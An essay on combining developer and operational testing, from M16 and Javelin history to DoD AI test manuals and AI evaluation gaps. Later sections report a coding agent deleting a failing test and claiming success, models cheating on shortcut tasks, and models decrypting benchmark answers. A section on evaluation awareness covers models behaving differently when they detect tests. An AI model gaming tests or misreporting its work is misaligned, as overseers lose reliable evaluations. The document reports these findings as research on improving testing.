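# Combining developer testing and operational testing by real users for AI systems

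## What developer tests and operational tests measure

Organisations that build complex technology usually test it in two ways. In a developer test (defence writers say "developmental test"), the builder or someone working for it runs the system under controlled conditions to find faults and check the system against its specification. In an operational test, typical users do realistic work with the system, in the configuration and setting in which they will later use it. These terms come from weapons procurement but also fit AI. For example, a chatbot's maker can run a developer test by scoring it on ten thousand exam questions, and an operational test by watching benefits clerks work with it for a month. A high exam score does not guarantee that the chatbot will work well for the clerks.

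Promoters of the XM16E1, the US Army's early version of the M16 rifle, had demonstrated it with cartridges containing IMR, an extruded powder made by Dupont. When the Army tried to buy cartridges in bulk in early 1964, Dupont could not reliably reach the required bullet speed within the pressure limit, and the Army approved a second propellant, Olin Mathieson's "ball" powder. According to the Department of the Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), the tests behind that approval did not measure the rifle's cyclic rate, the speed at which it fires on automatic. Ball powder pushed the rate above the specified maximum of 850 rounds a minute, and malfunctions also increased.

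Colt, the manufacturer, had told a joint committee of the armed services about the higher cyclic rate in March 1964. It also told the Army that more than half of Colt's rifles would fail the acceptance test for cyclic rate if the test used both powders. The Army let Colt test with IMR powder alone. Up to September 1966, forces in Vietnam used about 99 million rounds, 89 million of them loaded with ball powder. A House subcommittee published these findings in 1967, and the Army's own review panel agreed.

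The panel accepted that ball powder was the main contributor to the total number of malfunctions, but it disputed the powder's link to the most serious one, a spent case stuck in the chamber. It attributed that malfunction to poor cleaning, worn extractors and corroded chambers. An Air Force marksmanship unit and the rifle's designer had identified the need for a chamber brush by June 1963, but the Army did not award a contract for one until May 1966. Two of the roughly 250 tests of the weapon took place in the tropics, the only environment in which troops had used it in combat.

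Colt could have exposed the powder problem at the factory by testing the rifle with the cartridges that soldiers were going to fire. But finding the problems with the brushes and the corrosion probably required giving the rifle and the Army's issued cleaning kit to ordinary soldiers somewhere hot and wet.

### Meeting the specification and doing the job

The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, matches developer testing to verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements. It matches operational testing to validation, which checks whether the system performs as intended. Verification can't show whether the requirements were right, because they are written from a guess about what users will need.

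Developer tests are also useful for finding faults, which has little to do with prediction. The M16 panel wanted engineers to test the rifle under the harshest tolerable conditions, such as the temperature at which powder residue jams it most often, because faults show up fastest there. The panel added that such tests do not yield meaningful reliability figures for the field. A bad score under deliberate stress therefore does not predict field reliability, and neither does a good score under easy conditions.

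Section 139 of Title 10 (*Armed Forces*) of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions" of a weapon, a piece of equipment or a key component, to determine its effectiveness and suitability "for use in combat by typical military users". The definition also includes evaluating the results.

PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a plain-language guide to the statute, explains that tests based only on computer models, simulations or documents do not count as "field" tests. The requirement for "typical" users excludes experts. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the operational test of a radar upgrade for the AWACS surveillance aircraft. The testers excluded everyone who had flown on the engineering and developmental sorties and used crews with an ordinary mix of American and Canadian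 personnel. People who have spent months with a prototype know how to avoid its weaknesses, often without realizing it.

One of the statute's two criteria, operational effectiveness, is how well the system helps representative users do their task in a representative setting. The other, operational suitability, is whether people can use and sustain the system in the field. According to GAO, the Defense Department's list of suitability factors includes reliability, maintainability, safety and compatibility with other equipment. For a hospital AI tool, effectiveness might mean that nurses who use it catch more cases of sepsis. Suitability would cover whether it works during the night shift, how long a new nurse takes to learn it, and whether the staff mute its alarms.

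Suitability is easy to neglect because demonstrations rarely show it. The Javelin is an antitank missile that soldiers carry on foot. After its first operational test in 1993, the Army made more than 50 design changes, then argued that success in technical tests was enough to show that the missile was suitable for combat. The Pentagon's operational test office insisted on another trial, in which troops carried the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because a wiring harness on a restraining pin was badly designed, and the Army redesigned the assembly.

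Field data is not automatically better than test data. Marine combat reports from Vietnam, which were incomplete, gave lower rates than the Army's tests for every type of M16 malfunction except the stuck cartridge case. Observers at a test range can count every stoppage. The panel thought one reason for the difference was that men in combat are more likely to report jams that are hard to clear.

### Where AI evaluations fall

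Much confusion about AI testing comes from treating the model and the system as the same thing. The model is the trained component, which the system combines with an interface, tools, data, users and working procedures. The House subcommittee made a similar complaint about the M16. It said the weapon system consisted of the rifle and its ammunition, but the rifle's project manager did not appear to control the ammunition.

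A component that passes a test on its own may not work in the full system, as an earlier problem with the same rifle shows. Remington checked its cartridges in a test barrel, but nobody told it that Colt had changed the chamber of the production rifle on the designer's orders. The cartridges fit the test barrel but did not fit the rifle properly, and the remedy was to put new barrels on existing weapons. Similarly, a language model that does well in an evaluator's test software may do worse in a product that gives it different instructions, tools and documents.

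The table lists the common forms of AI test, roughly in order from the developer end of the scale to the operational end.

| Form of test | What it involves | Who works with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models | Usually nobody; a script submits the tasks |
| Capability evaluation | An attempt to establish what a model can do in some domain, often with tools and repeated tries | Specialists or a script |
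| Safety evaluation | A test of whether a system can cause harm through misuse, error or its own unintended actions | Usually specialists or a script |
| Silent trial | The system runs on live data, but its output stays hidden from the people making decisions | Nobody acts on the output |
| Uplift trial | An experiment that compares what people achieve with and without help from an AI system | Recruited participants |
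| Staged release | Opening a system to more users, or giving it more permissions, in steps that each depend on the results of the last | Real users |

An ordinary benchmark belongs with developer tests, no matter who runs it. When an outside laboratory scores a model on a public benchmark, it adds valuable independence, but the test still involves no users. Even a benchmark built from real patients' questions includes no patient who leaves out a symptom or misreads the answer. By the standard of the US statute, such a benchmark is closer to a simulation than to a field test.

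Most pre-release evaluations are closer to benchmarks than to operational tests. A capability evaluation usually measures the most that skilled people can get out of a model, while an operational test measures what typical users get in ordinary work, so the two results can differ widely and both be correct. Safety evaluations are harder to classify because they are defined by what testers look for, not by the method they use. A script that sends harmful requests to a bare model is a developer test, but an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a dangerous task with the model's help, is much closer to an operational test. Who counts as a typical user also depends on the threat. If the concern is a skilled attacker, then skilled attackers are the representative users, and a panel of ordinary customers would be unrealistic.

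### Why the United States created a separate office

The American armed services had operational testing well before 1983, but Congress doubted whether anyone with power over a weapons programme would act on an unwelcome result. The Heritage Foundation's *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* noted at the time that the official with overall responsibility for operational testing reported to the under secretary in charge of both developing and testing weapons.

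In GAO testimony to a Senate committee, *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, Conahan (1983) described decisions to move weapons into production before operational testing or despite its results. The Air Force approved new B-52 bomber avionics for production in July 1979 but didn't begin operational testing until June 1980. In 1982 the Navy's own test force found that the F/A-18 lacked range in the attack role, among other deficiencies, and recommended against approving it for service. That December the Navy recommended full production anyway, saying it had corrected the problems or would do so. Conahan blamed "enormous pressures to proceed with production" and asked for tests that used operators and support staff with the same qualifications as the people who would actually do the job.

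Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation later that year, over strong objections from Pentagon leaders, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. The director is independent of every official responsible for acquisition and can go to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The law also bars the department from giving the director any responsibility for developmental testing, apart from advising the officials who run it. The armed services still conduct the operational tests, but the director approves the plans and reports to the Secretary and Congress on the tests' adequacy and results.

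The office's formal independence did not guarantee that it would be effective. Time reported that GAO, in an early review of six weapon systems, judged the new office a failure. GAO was much more favorable in 1997, when it found across 13 case studies that the office's oversight made realistic and thorough testing more likely. Officials in the services objected that many of the extra tests were unnecessary or unaffordable. GAO mostly sided with the office, and cases like the Javelin support that judgment, though case studies cannot establish how much trouble the extra tests prevented overall. The office cannot stop a weapon from entering production, and it has recently lost staff after a 2025 order that Legis1 describes.

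### What isolation costs, and what integrated testing means

Developmental and operational tests that are judged separately also tend to be scheduled separately. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI testing in the US Department of the Air Force, describes traditional aircraft testing as two phases that do not overlap. A system that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it goes back to the engineers.

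This isolation can cause two problems. First, if the developer's tests leave out the field's ammunition, climate or users, the results describe conditions that will never occur in use, and managers may mistake them for a forecast. Second, an operational test that begins after the design is finished finds faults late, when they are already expensive to fix. Conahan warned the Senate of faulty weapons that would need costly redesign or retrofitting, and the M16 is an example. Its new buffer, which reduced the firing rate, entered production in December 1966, and its chrome-plated chamber, which resists corrosion, followed in September 1967. By then the rifle had been in large-scale production for more than two years.

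The National Academies committee thought the traditional division between developer and operational testing works worse for AI, even though software is cheaper to change than hardware. A deployed model is certain to meet conditions that its training data did not contain, so its owners will have to retrain it repeatedly. After each retraining, they must check the new version under the old conditions as well as the new ones. Development therefore never reaches a single end point after which operational testing can begin. This is the committee's engineering judgement and is not based on a measured comparison, but the reasoning holds for any model that its developer keeps updating.

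The usual answer is integrated testing. Developers and operational testers plan their tests together so that the data can serve both purposes, but each group still judges for itself whether the system is ready. If soldiers had carried the Javelin across country before one of the developer's routine firings, the engineers would have found the faulty harness sooner, and the operational testers would have gained a few data points on reliability.

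In 1995 the Secretary of Defense moved towards integrated testing with initiatives to involve operational testers earlier and to combine tests where possible. Merging the two test organisations is a different proposal. A single organisation under one chief could share data easily, but if that chief were also responsible for the programme's progress, the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 1983 would return. Running a developer test and then promptly running an operational one is not integrated testing either, because the operational testers receive a finished product and a passing result without having had a chance to request the measurements they will need.

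Joint planning does not make every result usable by both sides. Even if Colt had entered the results of its firings with IMR powder into a shared database the same day, an operational tester would have learned very little from them about a rifle loaded with ball powder.

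## Why results change between the developer's test and real use

Colt tested the M16 without the ammunition that most soldiers were going to fire. Developer tests of other weapons have left out other conditions of real use, and their results have often also been too good. The test-to-field gap is the difference between a system's result in developer testing and its result on the same measure in operational testing or real use.

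The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of why so many US weapons break down too often, compares developer and operational tests of 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004. Testers ran both kinds of test on each system fairly close together and used the same measure in both, some version of the average time between failures. *Reliability Growth* concludes that developer tests often overestimate how reliable a system will be under realistic conditions.

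It named four likely causes. Developer tests use highly trained operators, leave out the enemy and its countermeasures, follow a script that the operators often know in advance, and replace some of the system's functions with simulations. A single developer test can have all four faults, and the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

Many weapons do badly in operational tests. The Pentagon's operational test office sent Congress 52 system evaluations for 2006 to 2011, and according to the National Research Council, half of the systems missed their reliability threshold. The office judged 30% of them unsuitable, but the Pentagon did not cancel any. These figures are only indirect evidence of a gap between developer and operational test results, because some of the weapons may have missed the threshold in developer tests too.

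The failure rate has also changed over time. The department estimated that 41% of operational tests of its largest programmes met their reliability requirements between 1985 and 1990, but only 20% did between 1996 and 2000. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, blamed mid-1990s reforms that scrapped sets of military standards and cut the staff who oversaw engineering and developmental testing. If Kendall was right, operational results depend partly on how much effort goes into the earlier stages.

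### What differs in the field

A developer usually tests with its own technicians, who phrase requests well and notice when an answer looks wrong. Typical users get worse results, but they also differ widely from one group to another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. Some sessions came from a public dataset and the rest from staff at Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. Zhang looked for cases where agents oversold their success. For example, one agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

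A company that ran a pilot with Transluce's engineers would therefore have seen almost none of the problem. The two groups may have used different models for different work, so skill might explain only part of the difference between them. Still, an operational test can mislead as badly as a developer test if its users are unlike the people who will eventually use the system.

Real users' inputs differ from test inputs in quality and mix. Someone who collects test questions for a benefits chatbot tends to keep questions that are complete and have a clear right answer, while a real claimant may photograph half a letter and ask what it means. Poor inputs lower the results in real use, but a different mix of inputs can raise or lower them. A model that gets 60% of expert exam questions right may answer nearly everything correctly for customers who mostly ask about opening hours.

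Scripted tasks spare people the work of deciding what to do next. The National Research Council panel saw little reason for operators in a weapons test to know the exact sequence of actions in advance. Benchmark questions have a similar effect because their author has already chosen the relevant facts and put them into one message. Real conversations change direction, and some faults appear only after several turns. In Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Opus 5 reliably handled single harmful requests safely. In longer conversations, its advice on harm reduction (making a dangerous activity less dangerous) was sometimes lengthier and more detailed than the company wanted.

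The interface and the workflow determine whether a correct answer is useful. Problems in the connections between systems often appear first in operational tests, and the panel suspected that this is because developer tests simulate some functions. For example, a hospital's model might correctly warn of sepsis but send the warning to a nurse whose shift has just ended. Workflow can also improve results. If a benefits clerk checks each of the chatbot's answers against the rulebook, the clerk will catch some errors, and the two together may do better than the chatbot did in the laboratory.

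Adversaries look for the cases in which a system fails. *Squad X*, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to give small military units a better picture of their surroundings, partly through autonomous systems with new sensors. Its developers wanted a system that could detect people approaching a squad. To train it, they had Marines walk around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day they made it a game, which any Marine could win by touching the sensor without being detected.

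All eight Marines evaded an AI security camera. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, reports that two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

This was one informal trial, as a DARPA official remembered it, and Scharre warned that it did not show what AI could do even in 2023. But it shows why a larger developer test of the same kind might not have helped. If the engineers had tested the system on data held back from the six days, it would probably have done well, because the people in that data were walking. The Marines took only a day to find behaviour that the training data lacked, and they would have tried different tricks on a better detector.

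Configuration is another cause, and it affects nearly every published AI score. The developer or an outside tester often runs the model with different instructions and safeguards from those that users get. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its claude.ai website, where the company adds safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. A test without those instructions would underestimate how well the model handles harmful requests on the website, but it would be accurate for a product built without them.

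Safeguards can also change a capability score. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that requests that triggered the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could be passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Most evaluators used the programming interface, where they got a refusal instead unless they had turned on this fallback. Evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone and a "practical" score that included refusals and fallbacks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Customers need the practical score to know what the product will do, but the pure score is the relevant one for anyone worried about what the underlying model could do without its safeguards.

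Finally, conditions change after the test. Operational tests of weapons are short, so they often miss fatigue and ageing. Software does not wear out, but its users find new purposes for it and its owner replaces the model. OpenAI has pointed out that AI use has shifted so much in a few years that older public conversations may no longer reveal the failures in its current traffic. Likewise, a flawless operational trial with benefits clerks in March may be a poor guide by December if the rules, the model and the clerks' habits have all changed.

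### How much of the gap reweighting can correct

Arithmetic can correct some of these differences. Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the National Research Council panel a simple example. If only 10% of a vehicle's test drives covered rough terrain but 80% of its missions will, analysts can weight the failures that rough terrain caused as if 80% of the testing had taken place there.

The same method works for any success rate. Sort the cases into kinds, and for each kind let *p* be its share of all cases and *m* the success rate on it. The overall result is the sum of *p* times *m* over all the kinds. The gap then splits into two parts (Σ means "add up over all kinds of case"):

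field result − developer result = Σ (p_field − p_dev) · m_dev + Σ p_field · (m_field − m_dev)

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of cases, and the second is the effect of doing better or worse on the same kind of case. They add up to the whole gap because p_field · m_dev appears in both with opposite signs and cancels out.

Here is an invented example, in which a benefits chatbot gets simple and complicated questions.

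| Kind of question | Share in developer test | Share in the field | Success in developer test | Success in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Complicated | 20% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The developer measures a success rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. In the field, the chatbot's success rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, so the gap is −18 percentage points. The first sum is (0.5 − 0.8) × 95 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 60 = −10.5 points. The second is 0.5 × (90 − 95) + 0.5 × (50 − 60) = −7.5 points.

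The developer could have predicted the 10.5-point drop without an operational test. It needed only the field mix, which the benefits office might have had in its records of past enquiries. Weighting the developer's success rates by that mix gives a forecast of 77.5%, much closer to the field result than 88%. The remaining 7.5 points come from things like vague questions and a confusing screen, and the developer needs operational data to estimate them because it can't calculate them from its own results. Statisticians have combined operational and developer data in this way for vehicles such as the Army's Stryker.

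Reweighting works only if the developer tested every important kind of case. If a tenth of the claimants write in Polish and the test contained no Polish, the developer has no success rate for those claimants to reweight. Adversaries cause a similar problem when they behave in ways the data doesn't cover. For example, the Squad X training data contained no somersaulting Marines.

The split also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the cases. Suppose "complicated" covers both people with two jobs and people with a disputed tenancy, and the chatbot is much worse at tenancies. If tenancy disputes are more common in the field than in the test, the loss will appear in the second sum, even though a different mix caused it. A large second sum is therefore a reason to examine the cases more closely before blaming the users. A total gap of zero can also mislead, because an easier mix of questions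 in the field may hide worse answers to each kind.

Ellner's real example was a vehicle with a turret. In the developer test, the vehicle stood still and drew its power from the base, and the contractor's technicians operated it. In the operational test, soldiers drove it on its own power. Turret problems accounted for 8% of the failure rate in the developer test. When analysts reweighted the developer's data to match the planned pattern of use, that share rose to 23.9%. In the operational test, it was 60.4%.

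The formula does not apply exactly because these are shares of all failures, which also depend on how often the rest of the vehicle breaks. But reweighting accounted for less than a third of the difference between the two tests' results. It could not reproduce how movement, vehicle power and ordinary soldiers affected the turret, because the developer's test included none of these.

Another way to allow for the gap is to set the developer's target above the requirement. Ellner recommended this for the average time between failures, because he expected operational tests to reveal new kinds of failure and make some known kinds more frequent. The margin is limited because no system can be more than 100% reliable in the developer's test, and even a perfect score means little if that test can't produce the failures that occur in use.

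### How a good model can still give poor results

The second sum can be large even when each step seems to go fairly well. In another invented example, a chatbot advises people on a medical or legal problem. Users supply the facts it needs in 70% of cases. With those facts, the model gives the right answer 95% of the time, and users act on a right answer 80% of the time. If a person succeeds only when all three happen, the success rate is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 53%.

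A benchmark that supplies all the facts and scores only the model's answer would give a result of 95%. Both numbers are correct, but only the 53% describes what happens to users. An experiment in which members of the public consulted medical chatbots found this kind of drop.

Better follow-up questions from the chatbot could raise the success rate more than a better model would. A perfect model would raise it only from 53% to 56%. If better questions led users to supply the needed facts in 90% of cases, the rate would rise to 68%, with no improvement in the model's medical or legal knowledge. A developer that looks only at its benchmark would probably try to raise the 95% score instead.

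Each probability in the chain has to be measured among the cases that passed the previous step. The 80% should not come from a survey of how often people follow advice in general, because people may trust a right answer more or less than a wrong one. The example also leaves out both people who would have solved the problem without help and lucky guesses by a model that lacks the facts. An operational test can account for both if it includes a comparison group and records what users typed, what the chatbot answered and what the users did next.

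### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a rifle, a recent language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because a test often contains signs that it is a test, such as tidy formatting or a temptation placed where the model will easily find it. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". If a model acts on this awareness, its success rate on the same kind of case differs between testing and real use, so the effect belongs to the second sum and reweighting can't remove it.

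Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They showed each model transcripts of both and asked questions such as whether the conversation was more likely to come from a benchmark or a live product. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

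These scores show how well models can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not whether they consider the question while working or behave differently as a result. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up testing on its own less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, though both could distinguish tests from real use when asked. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it.

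Some models that seem to recognize a test are only recognizing its format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separates the format of a prompt from its context, so that a model can't identify a test just by noticing that the prompt looks like a benchmark question. Under this control, the best open model reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts by reading the internal activity of each of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects what the models do.

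The effect of recognising a test on a model's behaviour matters more, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, both in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the evaluations, although most people would expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it.

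Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Also telling them the purpose of the test changed performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models with the largest gaps also most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test can change its score, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap those beliefs explain, because the experiment changed only the evaluations and not the conditions of real use.

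A short note telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers a great deal. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own values bias their answers, and reports the effect of adding a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". Measured bias fell sharply in almost all the models. Most had shown little sign of recognising the test without the note, and the paper argues that the note should have changed nothing if they had secretly recognised it already. So test recognition probably did not distort the original results much, but a more recognisable version of the same test would have made the models look less biased than they are.

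peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried a similar line on a task with a tempting way to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the figures come from one artificial task, so even the 34% is not an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 cheats for customers.

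Besides announcing a test, both notices said it was about behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. That may be why they had an effect when OpenAI's plain statement did not, though differences between the models and tasks could also be the reason.

Researchers have also changed models' recognition of tests through steering, which means finding a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with awareness of a test, then strengthening or weakening it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that such steering changed safety-critical decisions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from talk of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave when given the opportunity. In those cases, the ordinary test had made the model look safer than it was. Steering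 may also disturb other things in the model, so users wouldn't necessarily see the same behavior.

Developers have started to publish how often newer models' recognition of a test seems to affect their choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites results from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something it did. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the behaviour changed, or even in which direction, so readers can't tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour in real use.

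Capability scores can also rise when a model recognises a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which can raise its score even if it is no better at searching.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That decision was defensible for a test meant only to forecast behaviour in use. A test that reveals a dangerous action is still useful for finding faults, whether or not the model recognised the test. For forecasts, developers have begun to build evaluations from real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes this approach partly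 because it gives models fewer signs that they are being tested.

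## How defence programmes join the two kinds of test

OpenAI can build tests from its users' real traffic, but a new military system has no users yet. US defence programmes are therefore supposed to start planning developer and operational tests together before they choose a company to build the system. The US Department of Defense (DoD) set out these rules in two manuals issued on 9 December 2024. Manual 5000.100 (DoD, 2024) explains how to plan tests for any system DoD buys, and Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) adds requirements for operational tests of systems that contain AI.

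In an invented example, the Army wants software that finds vehicles in video from a small drone and marks them on an analyst's screen. The analyst decides which ones to report.

### Planning the tests together

The programme manager, who is responsible for delivering the system, sets up an integrated test team while still working out how to buy the system. The team includes both developmental and operational testers, and for an AI system it must also include people who understand AI models and their data.

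The team's first useful product is a list of requirements for the contract. DoD wants operational testers to have access to the developer's training and validation data, trained models and training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's reported results. If the testers join after the Army has signed the contract, the company can refuse access or charge extra for it. People outside the company may then never find out that all its training video was filmed in summer.

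The team also writes a single test strategy, which records what the programme manager and the testers have agreed to test and why. The programme manager supplies model cards and data cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where its data came from. Operational testers supply the measures of effectiveness and suitability. The team decides how much testing the system needs by assessing the risks to the mission. A vague requirement can spoil this work. For example, "find 90% of vehicles" means little unless it also specifies the drone's height, the weather and the enemy's camouflage.

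Each strategy contains an "integrated decision support key". It lists the programme's main decisions and matches each one with the measures, pass criteria and data that it needs. A simplified key for the drone software might look like this:

| Decision | What officials need to know | Data that can tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Continue development | Does the model find vehicles in footage like the Army's? | The developer's results on test data that both sides hold |
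| Begin the operational test | Does the software still work on the drone's own computer and network? | Joint tests on the real hardware, with a few analysts |
| Give it to units | Do ordinary analysts report more vehicles correctly and in time? | The operational test, plus results on data the developer has never seen |
| Keep it in service | Has its performance changed? | Monitoring data and repeated tests |

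The key makes it harder to justify a decision with data about a different question, but officials can still decide before the relevant data are available. The Air Force approved the B-52's avionics before their operational test, and a key would have made the missing data more obvious without preventing the approval.

### Bringing field conditions into early tests

DoD wants the training, validation and test data to represent the conditions of use, so users and operational testers have to describe those conditions before the developer trains the model. In the drone programme, they might supply flight plans, weather records and footage from cameras that units already own. The developer delivers a series of trained models, and the team tests them alone and as part of the system.

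Engineers often compress a model so that it will run on a small computer, and DoD requires testers to consider how compression affects the model. Testers also have to allow for chance in training. Training twice on the same data may produce two different models, so a good result for one model is only weak evidence about a retrained version.

Some field conditions are too rare or dangerous to stage, so testers can combine real equipment with computer-generated forces and people in simulators. These early tests should produce a list of faults and a first estimate of how well the system will perform. The estimate will be wrong if the tests leave out whatever causes the failures, as the developer's turret test did by keeping the vehicle still.

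### The four datasets

DoD's AI manual distinguishes four datasets by what they are for and whether the developer may see them.

| Dataset | Purpose | Source of the examples | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes |
| Validation | Shows how well the model is learning and helps the developer choose settings | The same population as the training data | Yes |
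| Shared test | Measures what the trained model can and cannot do | Possibly the same population again | Yes, and so do the testers |
| Independent test | Measures operational performance | Existing military scenarios, with realistic, faulty and unfamiliar inputs | No |

Both sides hold the shared test set, so they can score the same model on the same examples and, if their results differ, look for the error in their scoring. But a developer that sees its mistakes on those examples can fix those mistakes and little else. The programme manager and the operational testers therefore appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test data. They keep the independent set from the developer, and it must share no examples with the other three sets.

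Suppose the drone software finds 95% of the vehicles in the shared set but only 80% in the independent set. The independent set has to cover familiar kinds of example as well as new ones, so the testers can split the result. Say that half its vehicles appear in familiar conditions, where the software finds 90% of them, and half appear in new conditions, where it finds 70%. Then:

95 − 80 = (95 − 90) + 0.5 × (90 − 70) = 5 + 10 points

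Unless the 5-point difference is due to chance, the developer has probably fitted its model too closely to the shared examples. The other 10 points were lost because of new conditions, such as snow, and more varied training data might recover some of them. A single score of 80% would not have shown these two losses separately.

A rule against shared examples does not guarantee independence. Two frames taken a second apart on the same flight are different examples, but a model that has learned from one will probably recognise the other. Testers should therefore put all the frames from a flight, and preferably from a location, in the same set. The independent set also loses value each time testers explain a failure to the developer, because the explanation reveals something about the set's contents. DoD suggests enlarging the set over time, which should help.

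### The operational test and the years after it

Each armed service has an operational test agency, separate from its programme offices, that runs the dedicated operational test. The programme manager supplies the system and its instructions, and an ordinary unit supplies the analysts and maintainers. The agency then reports on the system's effectiveness and suitability to the officials who decide whether to field it.

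For AI, DoD adds several measures of how people and the system work together. Testers must check whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. The drone software might find more vehicles than an unaided analyst on most days but still do badly in the test because analysts keep trusting it in fog.

Retraining a model partway through a test can undermine it. If the developer updates the model halfway through a two-week trial, testers have only a week of evidence on each version. DoD does not forbid this, but the test plan must state when and how often the developer trains the models, including during test events.

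Once units have the system, they supply data from real use, and testers watch for drift, a change in the inputs or in the model's performance. The programme manager must set criteria in advance for when to hold another operational test. DoD also wants fielded systems to have safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. These measures can fail for lack of data. A drone in a war zone may not have the bandwidth to send its video home, and there may be no record of which vehicles the software missed.

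Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI programme and a conventional software programme through the planning stage of the department's main route for buying software. They found weak or no direction on training data, model traceability, retraining triggers and drift, though supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps. Their list of the main governing documents omits Manual 5000.101, which requires triggers for new tests, so the rules are somewhat better than they suggest. But a programme office working from the same list would also miss the manual, which supports their complaint that the AI rules are scattered. They studied documents, so their work cannot show how often real programmes go wrong.

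### What the rules leave out

DoD's AI manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, but DoD promised to update it once test procedures for other kinds of AI had matured.

The four datasets help explain this limit. A tester can check whether the drone software found a truck because the correct answer comes with the picture, but a language model's battle plan has no single correct answer. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by making a sequence of choices towards a goal, and nobody can supply the right answer for every step.

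The exclusion still seems to be in force. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, has entries from 2025 and as late as April 2026, but none for a revised version of the manual. This is not conclusive, because the log's entry for 9 December 2024 names the parent instruction and not the manual.

The armed forces have adopted AI without waiting for new procedures. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through a military platform called the Maven Smart System. In August 2026 the Pentagon added two more chatbots to its internal AI portal, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to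 keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

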